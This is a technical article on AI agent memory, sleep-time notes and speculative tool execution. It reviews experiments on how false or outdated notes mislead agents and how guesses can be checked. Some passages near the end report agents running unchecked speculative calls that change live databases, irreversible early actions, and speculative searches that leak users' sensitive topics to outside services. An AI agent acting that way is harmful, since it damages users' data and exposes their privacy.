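The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A one-way ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the earlier route. Claude used a Pokémon Center as a landmark but wrongly noted that it was on the eastern side of the mountain. When it left the building, it therefore concluded that it had already crossed, and marked Mt. Moon as done. A few steps later it fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so it decided it had walked too far west.

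The researchers then ran the dreaming process on the folder with the false note. Claude compared the note with the transcripts, found the error and corrected it. In the next run, Claude went back through Mt. Moon and reached the next city. In a run that kept the false note, Claude returned to the earlier route three times, retreated to a town before the mountain and never got through.

This compares only two runs, and Claude might have got lost or recovered for other reasons. But it shows that a model can find this kind of error when it has the transcript. It also shows how a false note can persist despite contrary evidence, since Claude explained the fall in a way that let it keep the note.

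Anthropic's tests also suggest that newer models write better notes in the first place. In one test, Claude answered questions from a database, learned the correct answer after each, and could save a note for later questions. 机器之心 describes these differences:

- Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about why it had been wrong.
- Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one document and began to mark which facts it had checked.
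- Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed after seeing the grade, and wrote corrections for the wrong ones.
- Opus 5 was the first to test its explanations consistently and save the results as rules, usually with how it knew they were right.
- Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did the same, and scored about as well as Opus 5 when they had memory.

Sonnet 4.6 read its notes less than half the time before answering, compared with nine times in ten for Sonnet 5. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read the notes and test its guesses nearly doubled its score. But a rule to record only failures removed most of the benefit that Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 got from having a memory.

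In Pokémon Red, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 memory files after about 10,000 steps and had won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Claude Fable 5 had written ten files and won four badges. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model, so the notes can't fully explain the difference in badges. Still, many of Sonnet 3.7's files recorded details that soon went out of date, and it spent more and more time on the files instead of the game.

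### When the facts change

A note that was correct when written can also become wrong later. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with tasks in which an agent learns which tool works, and then a hidden change makes a different tool the right one. After the change, an agent whose memory kept every old record available succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory.

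Replacing old records with new ones did no better, because the system saved only successes. The agent followed the old record and failed, so it had no success to save in its place.

Their explanation comes down to a simple condition. Memory does more harm than good when

ξη > b

where ξ is the chance that an outdated record reaches the prompt, η is the chance that the agent follows it, and b is the benefit of whatever memories are still correct. An outdated record is often a close match to the question, which makes ξ high. Confident wording probably raises η.

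Zhou and colleagues' system, TEPA, withdraws a record from retrieval after enough recent failures but keeps it in an archive. It succeeded 95% of the time after the change, and most of its errors came in the first few tasks, before there were enough failures to withdraw the old records. In a test with user preferences instead of tools, the old-record memory scored 14% after a reversal, compared with 84% for no memory and 87% for a version of TEPA that also tests new records before using them.

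These agents were simple programs that acted on whatever memory returned, so the figures measure the effect of the memory rules, not how often a language model would follow an outdated note, since a model might notice the conflict. TEPA also has to detect when two records are about the same thing, which is easy for a labelled setting and much harder for free text.

A survey of 435 papers on always-on agents concluded that the field has paid less attention to withdrawing memories than to collecting them (cited in Bronsdon, 2026, *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*).

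### Keeping the original record

Offline rewriting damaged notes in the ARC-AGI experiments but repaired one in Pokémon Red, most likely because the model could check the note against its source only in Pokémon Red. At each ARC-AGI update, GPT-5.4 received its existing notes and one solved puzzle, so it could reword a lesson from an earlier puzzle without seeing that puzzle again. In the Pokémon Red dreaming test, Claude had both the note and the transcript it came from.

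A larger Anthropic experiment fits this explanation and shows that a long series of rewrites can improve notes. Claude Opus 5 built a set of linked reference pages from about 350,000 company files over 128 sessions. Each session continued from the last, and the agents compared claims in the pages with the original files. The share of grading criteria met on 25 test questions rose from 13% after two sessions to 48% after 128.

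Even then, the original files were more useful than the notes alone. Searching the files met 53% of the criteria without the reference pages and 61% with them.

Anthropic's process has also lost information by summarising. When several agents wrote to a shared table of contract terms, they overwrote each other's entries, and a legal brief based on the table covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Coverage improved after Claude revised the instructions so that a single agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word.

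None of the experiments described here tested the explanation directly by running the same dreaming process with and without the transcripts. The studies also used different models and tasks. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, warns against combining even Anthropic's own experiments into a single ranking of memory methods.

A system can keep every original record but load only a short set of notes into the prompt, looking up the source when it needs to. The full set of records grows without limit, and the TEPA results show what can happen when outdated records stay in use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file at the start of a session and uses them as an index to the rest. An error in those lines still reaches every session, so those lines are the most worth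 checking.

This check can miss errors because the transcript contains the model's own claims as well as tool results and users' statements. Jiang and colleagues found that an error repeated consistently throughout memory can pass every check against that memory. In the boxing run, for example, a reviewer that counted the agent's earlier notes as evidence would have found Fury's invented defeat by Bivol marked "confirmed".

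## When pre-generated context helps and when it harms

Whether preparation is worth having depends on its average effect, which a developer can't judge from individual bad runs. *IdleSpec* measured this effect by running the same agents with and without sleep-time compute during tool calls. Accuracy fell for one small model and hardly changed for the other two.

### Sleep-time compute inside agents

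The agents attempted all 165 validation tasks of GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, and the first 50 questions of FRAMES. Each agent ran three times with different random seeds. The first figure in each pair is accuracy without idle-time work, and the second is accuracy with sleep-time compute:

| Test set | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma4-E4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 (53 tasks) | 37.7% → 36.5% | 36.5% → 41.5% | 62.3% → 62.9% |
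| GAIA Level 2 (86 tasks) | 26.4% → 21.3% | 25.6% → 23.6% | 39.9% → 44.2% |
| GAIA Level 3 (26 tasks) | 11.5% → 9.0% | 11.5% → 9.0% | 25.6% → 20.5% |
| FRAMES (50 questions) | 57.3% → 50.7% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 74.0% → 72.7% |
| Average of the four rows | 33.2% → 29.4% | 30.9% → 31.0% | 50.5% → 50.1% |

The average gives each row equal weight, so the 26 tasks in Level 3 count as much as the 86 in Level 2. Counting all 645 runs equally turns Gemini's small loss into a small gain, from 333 correct runs to 339, because its 11 extra correct runs on Level 2 outweigh the four it lost on Level 3. Qwen3.5-4B falls from 223 correct runs to 196, and Gemma4-E4B rises from 208 to 209.

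Only the Qwen loss is large enough to need explaining, and even that could be partly chance. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten, and the reported error margins overlap on all four test sets. But Qwen did worse on all four, so at least some real harm is likely.

The notes didn't save Qwen much work either. On GAIA Level 2, it used 7,048 output tokens outside idle time with notes and 7,126 without them. Writing the notes took another 3,393 tokens. Lin and colleagues found a much larger saving in mathematics.

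*IdleSpec* also tested Gemini on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours each. With sleep-time compute, the gold-medal rate fell from 18.2% to 13.6%, which the paper takes as a sign that prepared text can mislead. But that is a drop from four gold medals to three, on a single seed, and each agent won eight medals in total. The number of entries that beat the median competitor rose from nine to 13 with sleep-time compute, a bigger change than the drop in gold medals.

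### Whether hallucination caused the loss

*IdleSpec* attributes the drop in accuracy to hallucinations in the notes, and suggests that small open models are affected most. The World Cup and boxing runs show that hallucinated notes can reduce accuracy, but not how many of Qwen's lost answers they account for.

Gemma4-E4B is also a small open model, but its average didn't fall. It may have written fewer false notes than Qwen, or relied on them less. Qwen's drop may also be due to chance.

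No experiment in the paper varied only the truth of the notes. A direct test would stop an agent at the same point many times and each time give it a correct note, a false note of the same length and style, a true note about something else, or no note. Comparing the first two conditions would measure the harm from falsehood, and comparing the last two would measure the harm from extra text.

The worker's prompt, adapted from the mathematics experiments, is another possible cause. Three versions of it scored almost the same on GAIA, but that check used only one seed and only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no average loss, so a poor prompt could still have hurt Qwen. The original version scored 44.5% on that seed but 42.5% across the three seeds of the main comparison (taking the unweighted mean of the three levels), so the seed made more difference than the wording.

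Distraction is the main rival explanation. A true note can still draw the executor's attention to the wrong part of a task, or bury a useful search result under text it doesn't need. In *IdleSpec*, when agents spent the wait summarising their work so far, accuracy didn't consistently improve either, and in some cases it fell. A summary needs no predictions about the next search result, so invented predictions are unlikely to be the only problem. But summaries can also contain errors, so this result points to distraction without isolating its effect.

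### Predictable questions and small budgets

Lin and colleagues varied the question and the amount of reasoning, and found that preparation helped more on word problems when the question was more predictable.

We would expect this if the notes help by containing all or most of the answer. But the predictable questions were also much simpler, according to the paper. Notes may help with a simple question because the worker predicted it, or because almost any reasonable notes would contain the answer. Telling these apart would require comparing predictable and unpredictable questions of equal difficulty. The test also used the smallest reasoning budget, where the executor depends most on its notes.

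Lin and colleagues suggest that distraction also explains why preparation stopped helping at large budgets. This would fit their finding that five parallel sets of notes generally beat ten. All the sets come from the same short context, so the extra sets probably repeat the useful calculations and add more useless ones. They may also add arithmetic mistakes, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those mistakes from that of distraction.

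The clearest sign of distraction comes from the paper's software study, which used 33 pull requests (proposed code changes) from two open-source projects, each adding a feature and modifying at least three files. During idle time, the agent read related pull requests and explored the code. It then received the new request and tried to implement it. The study compared the files the agent edited with those the developers had changed.

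At high budgets, the agent without preparation had higher precision: a larger share of the files it edited were ones the developers had also changed. Recall, the share of the developers' files that the agent found, was about the same for both agents. Lin and colleagues think the prepared agent edited more files because it had explored more of them. Even accurate information about those files could give the agent more places to make unnecessary changes.

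The study probably overstates the benefit of preparation, because the researchers picked the related pull requests by grouping them with the one the agent would later have to implement. A worker in real use wouldn't know which request was coming. The study also measured only which files the agent edited, not whether the new features worked.

### Mixing retrieved and predicted code

Programming also provides the most direct test of how much guessing a prepared context should contain. In *SpecAgent*, Ma, Koul and colleagues (2025) built an agent that prepares material for code completion, in which a model fills in a function while a programmer works. The agent explores the project before the programmer starts on the function and stores 12 blocks of text for each file, which the completion model later reads along with the surrounding code.

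There are two kinds of block. Retrieved blocks contain existing material from elsewhere in the project, such as a helper function and a short explanation of why it matters. Predicted blocks contain complete functions that the agent thinks the programmer might write next. Ma and colleagues kept the total at 12 and varied the mixture. They tested it on 980 problems from 11 popular open-source projects, counting a problem as solved if the model's first attempt passed the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet prepared the blocks in one version of the experiment and Qwen3-Coder in the other:

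| Predicted blocks | Retrieved blocks | Solved, blocks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Solved, blocks by Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 20.92% | 17.76% |
| 1 | 11 | 27.76% | 21.84% |
| 3 | 9 | 27.86% | 21.63% |
| 6 | 6 | 24.29% | 20.51% |
| 12 | 0 | 22.35% | 19.80% |

(For Qwen3-Coder with three predictions, the paper gives 20.20% elsewhere.)

Most of the benefit came from the first prediction. With Claude's blocks, replacing one retrieved block with one prediction raised the number of problems solved by 67, and going from one prediction to three raised it by only one more. With six or twelve predictions, the score fell.

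Each added prediction replaced a retrieved block, so going from three predictions to 12 removed all nine remaining blocks of real code. That loss, rather than wrong predictions, could explain part or all of the drop. An experiment that kept nine retrieved blocks while adding predictions would separate the two effects. Ma and colleagues also didn't report how many predictions matched the function the programmer eventually wrote.

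Even 12 predictions did better than 12 retrieved blocks, and better than the 16.22% the completion model scored with nothing from other files, so guesses helped on average in this setting. One likely reason is that the completion model is given the new function's name and description before it writes, which makes it fairly obvious when a predicted function does something else. An executor given "The user is travelling to Porto" has no similar description to check the guess against.

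Real code could also lower the score. When the researchers added keyword search results to the best mixture, the score fell from 27.86% to 25.10%, and adding semantic search results had a similar effect. They attribute this to noise, but the prompt had a 10,000-token limit for material from other files, so the extra results may have pushed out better ones. With Qwen3-Coder's blocks, the same additions raised the score slightly.

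The predictions may also have been unusually accurate. Another agent recreated each project as it was before the function existed by removing the function and all references to it. This kept the predicting model from finding clues in the project, but the model may have seen the same popular code in training. Predictions about a company's private code would probably be right less often.

### A break-even rule

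These results fit a simple rule. Suppose a note is right with probability p. A right note raises the chance of a correct answer by g, and a wrong one lowers it by l. The average change in accuracy is

pg − (1 − p)l

and this is positive only when

p > l / (g + l)

For example, if an agent answers 60% of questions correctly without notes, 80% with a right note and 20% with a wrong one, the gain g from a right note is 20 points and the loss l from a wrong one is 40. Notes then raise average accuracy only if more than 40/60, or 67%, of them are right. If a wrong note lowered accuracy by only 5 points, the threshold would be 20%. The threshold is higher if the average gain must also justify the resources used to write the notes.

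The rule treats every note as either right or wrong, but many notes are true but irrelevant. In the earlier illustration, 51% of notes anticipated the question and were fully correct, 9% anticipated it but contained a false statement, and 40% were about some other question. If every note in the last two groups lowers performance by the full 40 points, the agent loses 9.4 points on average. If notes about another question have no effect, it gains 6.6 points. Irrelevant notes would have to lower performance by 16.5 points each to cancel that gain. A developer therefore needs to know how much irrelevant text distracts the executor as well as how often the worker is wrong.

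Both g and l also depend on how well the executor does by itself. Take the extreme case in which a right note guarantees a correct answer and a wrong note guarantees a wrong one. If the executor would otherwise be right with probability a, then g is 1 − a and l is a, and the threshold becomes

a / (1 − a + a) = a

Preparation helps only if the note is more reliable than the executor's own work. An executor that is right 60% of the time needs notes that are right more than 60% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time needs almost perfect notes. More reasoning makes the executor more accurate, so the threshold rises with the reasoning budget. This could produce the pattern that Lin and colleagues found at high budgets even if the notes didn't distract the executor.

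The threshold is lower when the executor catches errors in the notes. If the same 60% executor noticed half of the wrong notes and then worked as usual, l would fall from 60 points to 30, and the threshold from 60% to 43%.

### Gains and costs in live conversation

The rule is hard to apply to *IdleSpec* because the paper doesn't report what share of the notes were right. *Don't Wait to Reply* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which used newer models, comes closer to measuring both sides, but for waiting time rather than accuracy. While the user was typing, the models predicted what the user would say next and reasoned about each predicted reply. When the real reply arrived, the software picked the closest prediction and checked the prepared reasoning against the real reply, token by token. It kept only the reasoning before the first token that failed.

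They tested this in 20 Questions, in simulated medical consultations, and in conversations where the model had to work out what a user wanted. The results for Qwen3.6-27B were:

| Task | Accuracy without → with preparation | Average wait without → with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions | 81.1% → 82.7% | 2.15 s → 1.03 s |
| Medical consultations | 46.7% → 47.4% | 2.56 s → 1.43 s |
| Finding out what the user wants | 83.0% → 83.7% | 3.04 s → 2.32 s |

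The wait fell by 52% in 20 Questions, where the reply is usually yes or no, by 44% in the consultations, and by 24% in the third task, where replies were hardest to predict. The tasks ranked in the same order for Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-122B, and both models' accuracy stayed within two points of ordinary reasoning. The waits are simulated at a fixed speed of 100 tokens per second.

In 20 Questions, Wang and colleagues also made the model prepare for a reply that they knew to be wrong. Accuracy was 83.0%, so the wrong guess did no visible harm to the answers, but the wait rose to 2.56 seconds. The predictions in the main test always included the real reply. Successful preparation therefore saved 2.15 − 1.03 = 1.12 seconds, and a wrong guess cost 2.56 − 2.15 = 0.41 seconds. The break-even point is

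0.41 / (1.12 + 0.41) = 27%

A system that anticipated 45% of replies, as ProAct did with predictable requests, would clear that easily.

The rule is only approximate here. When the model prepared for a single reply, it anticipated the real one 61% of the time. The rule predicts an average wait of 1.63 seconds at that rate, but the measured wait was 1.29 seconds. With only one reply to prepare for, the model may finish more of its reasoning before the user stops typing, so a correct guess would save more time.

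Wrong guesses usually do little harm in this system because it discards most of the reasoning that depends on them. But in the medical consultations, preparing for an empty reply lowered accuracy to 43.7%, three percentage points below the score with no preparation. Predicting several replies also takes extra computation, which the waiting times don't include.

### Memory compared with searching the original

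Instead of preparing long-term memory in advance, an agent can keep the full history and search it when a question arrives. In *Memory Tax*, He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) compared 11 memory systems with this kind of search, using three question sets and three models: GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-4B.

In 90 of the 99 comparisons, the memory system scored lower than a search that could make a second query if the first results were insufficient. It scored lower than a single search in 75 comparisons, higher in 22 and the same in two. The memory systems also cost substantially more to run.

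An average can hide large effects in both directions. On questions about users' preferences, the SimpleMem system scored 46.7% with Qwen3.6-27B, and a single search scored 46.8%. Yet SimpleMem got 11.2% of the questions wrong that the search had got right, so it gained about as many elsewhere. He and colleagues call the losses the memory tax and the gains the memory benefit. Gemini's nearly flat average in *IdleSpec* might likewise combine the effects of helpful and harmful notes, but the published totals don't show this.

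Much of the tax came from ordinary loss of information. The system failed to store some facts and made others harder to find by splitting them across several notes, mixing them with unrelated material or rewording them. When the researchers let SimpleMem search the original history as well as its notes, its score on a test of long conversations rose from 73.6% to 82.8%, and its tax fell from 12.0% to 5.2%.

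The type of task matters too. He et al. found that condensing long records of web tasks into short workflows could work better than retrieving the full records, but several memory methods did worse than plain retrieval on tasks with other tools. They also note that many current tests rely on details that a simple search can find, so prepared notes can add little.

*MemDerive* (2026) tests questions whose answers have to be worked out from many changing records. The four memory systems it compares answered 30% to 48% of them correctly, while a plain keyword search answered 58% correctly.

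A system can also postpone the rewriting until the question arrives. It then knows which details matter, but the user has to wait while it rewrites. As a compromise, He and colleagues suggest using a person's past interests and habits to predict which information they will need. In the break-even rule, better predictions would raise p, but the system would still need the original records to keep l small when a prediction was wrong.

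## Drafting conditional plans and checking guesses before use

An agent can guess its next step while a tool runs without committing to the guess. In *IdleSpec*, the agent drafts several possible next steps during this time, then decides which to use, if any, after reading the tool's result. Speculative execution instead starts the predicted next step early, and a program discards the work if the agent chooses a different step once the result arrives.

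### Plans for success and for failure

The *IdleSpec* agent has two drafting prompts. The progressive prompt tells the model to assume the tool will return a useful result and to write the best next step. The recovery prompt tells it to assume the current step has failed or got stuck and to propose one plan with a different approach.

At each tool call, the agent does the following:

1. It starts the tool.
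2. While the tool runs, it picks one of the two prompts at random and writes a draft. The prompt includes the earlier drafts from the same wait, so that the new one can differ from them.
3. It repeats this until the result arrives, then abandons any unfinished draft. It keeps at most five.
4. It judges from the result whether the task is on track, which changes the odds of picking each prompt during the next wait.
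5. It reads the drafts together with the result and chooses its next step. The prompt says that it "may use these plans as starting points" but is free to do something else.

The agent then deletes the drafts. A bad draft can still affect later steps only if the agent has already acted on it or repeated it in its reasoning.

In the OpenCV run, the agent's first progressive draft was a plan to get the contributor list once it had the version number. The draft avoided the risk of a wrong version number by not including one. A sleep-time worker that makes as many inferences as possible might have guessed the number.

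Recovery drafts can also help when the agent misreads the question. In the World Cup run, the agent had just learned that Argentina won in 2022. One recovery draft included a check on whether "holders" meant the winner in a particular year or the winner of the latest tournament before that date. The agent then looked up the 2018 winner and answered "France". The agent without idle-time work had missed this distinction.

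### Choosing which kind to draft

The choice of prompt depends on p, the chance that the model will judge the task to be on track after a tool call. A beta distribution, Beta(α, β), represents the uncertainty about p, where α is one plus the number of "on track" judgements so far and β is one plus the number of "needs recovery" judgements. Before each draft, the program draws a random value of p from this distribution. It uses the progressive prompt if the value is above 0.5 and the recovery prompt otherwise.

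α and β both start at 1, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, so each prompt has a 50% chance.

Suppose the first search finds the version number and the model judges the task to be on track. α rises to 2. The density of Beta(2, 1) is 2p, so the chance of a progressive draft is

∫ 2p dp from 0.5 to 1 = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75

Suppose the next search returns nothing useful and the model judges that the task needs recovery. β then rises to 2, equal to α. The density of Beta(2, 2) is 6p(1 − p), which is symmetric around one half, so the chance returns to 50%. If the model had instead judged the task "on track" a second time, the distribution would have been Beta(3, 1), with density 3p², and the chance would have risen to 1 − 0.125 = 87.5%.

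This rule never rules out either prompt, but it reacts slowly after a run of successes. After five "on track" judgements, the chance of a progressive draft is 98%. One "needs recovery" judgement lowers it only to 94%. If the agent then writes five drafts, the chance that at least one is a recovery plan is only 28%.

However, the choice rule may not matter much. On FRAMES with Qwen3.5-4B, the beta distribution gave 65.3% accuracy and picking a prompt at random gave 63.3%, a difference of three runs out of 150. Following the latest judgement directly gave 60.7%.

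### Accuracy with and without drafts

*IdleSpec* improved on the unmodified agent for all three models. The table gives average accuracy over the three GAIA levels and FRAMES, with the number of correct runs out of 645 in brackets:

| Model | No idle-time work | Sleep-time compute | *IdleSpec* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.9% (208) | 31.0% (209) | 35.5% (237) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.2% (223) | 29.4% (196) | 40.0% (262) |
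| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.5% (333) | 50.1% (339) | 55.6% (367) |

If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gain as large as Qwen's about one time in 40. Accuracy also rose in all 12 combinations of model and test set, which is harder to attribute to chance. In a second agent framework, SmolAgents, Gemini's average on GAIA rose from 41.6% to 48.9%. The evidence from MLE-Bench Lite is weaker, because a rise from eight medals to ten in a single set of 22 competitions could easily be chance.

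As expected, *IdleSpec* also helped more on GAIA tasks whose tool calls left time for drafting. Where fewer than a quarter of the tool calls were too short for drafting, accuracy rose from 39% to 46%. Where more than three-quarters were too short, accuracy was 50.0% with or without *IdleSpec*.

### Optional drafts and mandatory ones

The drafts helped most when the agent was free to ignore them. On FRAMES with Qwen3.5-4B, the researchers changed only how the agent used its drafts:

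| Use of the drafts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No drafts | 57.3% |
| Agent must follow them | 57.3% |
| Agent selects one plan | 59.3% |
| Agent may use, combine or ignore them | 65.3% |

Making the drafts mandatory eliminated the whole gain. The most likely reason is that the agent wrote every plan before it had seen the result, and sometimes none of them fits. A progressive plan and a recovery plan also often contradict each other, so an agent can't follow both. This is a less likely explanation because selecting a single plan avoids the conflict and still did much worse than treating the drafts as optional.

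Gemini also did best with both kinds of draft, averaging 48.2% on GAIA, compared with 44.7% with only progressive drafts, 44.0% with only recovery drafts and 42.6% with none.

These tests don't show which feature of *IdleSpec* explains its advantage over sleep-time compute, because the methods differ in several ways. *IdleSpec* writes plans instead of inferences, prepares for failure, tells the agent that the text is optional, and fills 35% of the waiting time on GAIA, compared with 13% for sleep-time compute. The researchers did not test sleep-time notes with the same optional wording, which alone might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

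### Why planning beat summarizing and reflecting

The researchers chose plans after comparing three uses of idle time on GAIA. Only planning matched or beat the unmodified agent at every difficulty level. Their explanation is that a summary or reflection must commit to one interpretation of the run before the result arrives, while a plan can be conditional: if A holds, do X; otherwise, do Y.

The OpenCV draft fits this explanation, since it left a blank for the version number. But nothing in the method keeps facts out of a plan. Another recovery draft in the World Cup run named France as the 2018 winner before the agent had looked this up. France was correct, but a wrong answer would have put a false statement in the draft, much like those in a sleep-time note. The plan was to search for the winner, though, so the search would probably have exposed the error.

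### What the drafts cost

Drafting adds little waiting time but many tokens. The researchers counted output tokens on GAIA Level 2 with Qwen3.5-4B, and compared *IdleSpec* with an agent that writes a plan after each tool result:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens during waits | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 26.4% | 0 | 7,126 |
| Planning after each result | 32.2% | 0 | 12,234 |
| *IdleSpec* | 31.8% | 5,284 | 5,966 |

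*IdleSpec* used 58% more output tokens than the unmodified agent. The bill could rise by more than that, because each draft is a separate model call that processes the task again, and the table leaves out input tokens. The time per task hardly changed. With Gemini, Level 2 tasks took 196 seconds instead of 191.

Planning after each result was about as accurate and doesn't require guessing the result. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from planning itself, while planning during idle time saves the user from waiting for the plans. Using both methods raised accuracy to 35.3%.

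### Starting the next step early

Speculative execution applies the idea behind speculative decoding to whole actions. In the version Ye and colleagues describe, the agent sends a real request, such as a web search, and a fast model guesses the response while the agent waits. The system works out which request would follow from that guess and sends it early. When the real response arrives, the main model decides on the next request. If the system has already sent that request, the agent uses its result. Otherwise, the system discards the early work and sends the new request.

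Ye and colleagues tested this in chess, with GPT-5 playing both sides at high reasoning effort. While one player was thinking, GPT-5 at low effort guessed three likely moves, and the other player started analysing a reply to each. Across five runs of 30 moves, one of the three guesses was right 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time.

In a long task, the expected share of time saved is

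p/(1 + p) × α/(α + β)

Here p is the chance that a guess is right, and α and β are now the speeds of the guesser and of the real request. The second factor approaches 1 when guessing is much faster than waiting. The first factor is at most one half, because after a right guess the next step is already running, and the system doesn't guess again until it finishes. At the chess hit rate, even instant guesses would save no more than 0.547/1.547, or 35%.

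Guessing several steps ahead raises the limit, but a whole chain of guesses is rarely right. In recorded runs of command-line agents, *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that predictions matched 20.9% of the time for one step, 2.4% for three steps in a row and 1.2% for five.

### Conditions for an unchanged answer

Ye and colleagues call their method lossless, meaning that the agent does no worse than it would without guessing. This depends on three safeguards. The system must confirm that the step it took early is equivalent to the one the main model chose. Early steps must change nothing outside the system, or only things the system can isolate or undo. When a guess is wrong, the system must restore the earlier state. The agent can therefore run a search or fill a shopping cart early, but not delete a record or place an order.

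Matching the request is not always enough, because the same command can return a different result if another step has changed a file in the meantime. Chen and colleagues therefore run each early command in a private copy of the environment and keep its result only if both the command and the starting state match. Their system also guesses what a tool will return and lets the agent continue from the guess, but keeps that work only if the real text matches the guess byte for byte. In replays of recorded runs, the system cut total time by 11.8% to 32.5%. *BunshinRL* (2026) similarly gives each guess a private workspace. After a mismatch, it discards the changes and restarts from the last valid snapshot.

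Working on a private copy cannot undo an action such as sending an email. *SPECMEM* (2026) simulated streams of 400 tool calls and compared three rules for which calls may run early. One rule allowed only tools whose developers had declared them safe, so by construction it caused no irreversible harm. It let about 214 calls per stream run early and delayed about 41 correct guesses. Another rule allowed calls based on confidence in the guess, which reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

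Speculative searches can reveal sensitive information about a user even if they change nothing. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. An agent that searches speculatively might also look up free apartments and personal loans, and the outside services keep those queries after the agent discards the results. On 30 hand-written tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to identify the sensitive topic from what the services could see. It succeeded 44% of the time when the agent sent only the requests it needed, and 97% of the time when the agent also sent speculative requests. Restricting speculative requests to read-only tools didn't help, but rewriting sensitive terms before sending them lowered the rate to 53%.

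### When the check is missing

Speculative execution differs from ordinary pre-generated context because it checks the guess against the real response. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the code that Ye and colleagues had released and tested it on simulated customer service. The code guessed the customer's next message and made up to five tool calls based on the guess. It then added the calls and their results to the context without comparing the guess with the real message.

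| | Airline tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Large model alone | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Large model with unchecked guesses | 72.0% | 48.5% |

The large model did worse with the unchecked guesses than the small model did alone. But the code also ran its early calls, including calls that could change data, on the live database. Wang and colleagues did not work out how much of the drop came from changed data and how much from misleading context. The results apply to the released code, not to the guarded design in the original paper.

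An exact check also rejects steps that are different but equally good. In Wang and colleagues' system, a small model drafts several steps using real read-only tool calls, and stops before the first action that would change anything. A large model reviews the draft and keeps everything before the first step it considers wrong. On the retail tasks, the system succeeded 87.7% of the time, in about half the time the large model needed alone. When the reviewer accepted only the exact steps it would have taken itself, success fell to 82.5%.

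A reviewer's judgement can't guarantee the same result, though. On a set of long business tasks, the reviewed drafts succeeded 10.5% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the large model alone.

### Speculators that learn from past runs

Most speculators start every task with no record of earlier ones. In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave a speculator three kinds of memory: counts of which action tends to follow which, excerpts from similar past tasks, and a list of mistakes it had made at least three times. The share of correct predictions rose from 16.3% to 40.0% in a simulated household, where many tasks follow the same routine, but only from 19.8% to 23.7% in web navigation.

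A false memory does less harm here than in the systems that answer users from stored notes. The main model never receives the speculator's memory, so a false record can cause a wrong guess but not a wrong answer.

In a live test on 300 questions that required Wikipedia searches, 40% of the predictions were right, but they saved only 892 of 19,024 seconds, or about 5%. The hit rate can be a poor guide to the time saved because a few slow calls often account for most of the waiting. In the command-line runs that Chen and colleagues studied, 17% of the calls took 97% of the tool time, so predicting only those calls would save far more time than predicting all the others.

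*Speculate While You Reason* (2026) trains the agent to predict its own next tool call instead of using a separate memory. The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, and the agent remained about as successful at its tasks.

A system can also save wrong guesses for later use. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a small model fetch web pages that the agent might want next. Pages that the agent doesn't open stay in a cache in case it requests them later. This cut the time spent waiting for web pages by a factor of up to 3.2. Cached pages can go out of date, but they are safer to keep than guesses about their contents because they are real observations and the agent sees one only when it requests it.

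### Keeping, discarding and referring to guesses

The methods differ in what happens to a wrong guess, and this also determines whether they can improve an answer:

| | Wrong guess | Can it improve answers? | How an error reaches the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-time notes | Stays in the prompt | Yes | The executor takes it as fact |
| Speculative execution | The program discards it | No, it saves time | The check or the isolation fails |
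| Optional drafts | Stays in the prompt for one step | Yes | The agent chooses to follow it |

An agent with a strict check takes the same steps it would have taken alone, including the wrong ones. With this check, the unmodified agent in the World Cup task would still have answered "Argentina", only sooner. An optional draft can correct that answer to "France", but it can also make a right answer wrong.

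*IdleSpec* reports only totals, so we can't tell how often this happens. Qwen's 39 extra correct runs could be 39 gains and no losses, or 80 gains and 41 losses. The same model also writes and judges each draft, so a false assumption about boxing in the draft may persist when the model checks it, unless the tool result contradicts it.

Using a guess immediately makes sense when a mistake does little harm and doesn't last long. Ye and colleagues had a fast model adjust a Linux scheduling setting every second, while a slower model chose more carefully every 10 to 15 seconds and overwrote the fast model's setting. After they deliberately chose a bad setting, 95th-percentile response times averaged 37.9 milliseconds with both models and 54.0 with the slow one alone. A bad guess lasted only until the next adjustment, but nothing automatically replaces a false date in an agent's notes.

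A developer could also combine the two approaches. While the first OpenCV search ran, for example, the agent could draft a plan for finding the contributor list, and the software could start fetching lists for likely versions. The agent would read the plan as a suggestion but see a list only if it asked for that version, so a wrong guess about the version number would never enter its prompt.

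## Grounding, labelling and filtering what is prepared

Optional drafts and speculative execution limit the damage from a wrong guess after the agent has made it. Developers can also act earlier, by having the worker look facts up instead of inferring them and by keeping a record of where each statement came from.

### Predicting a need and looking up the facts

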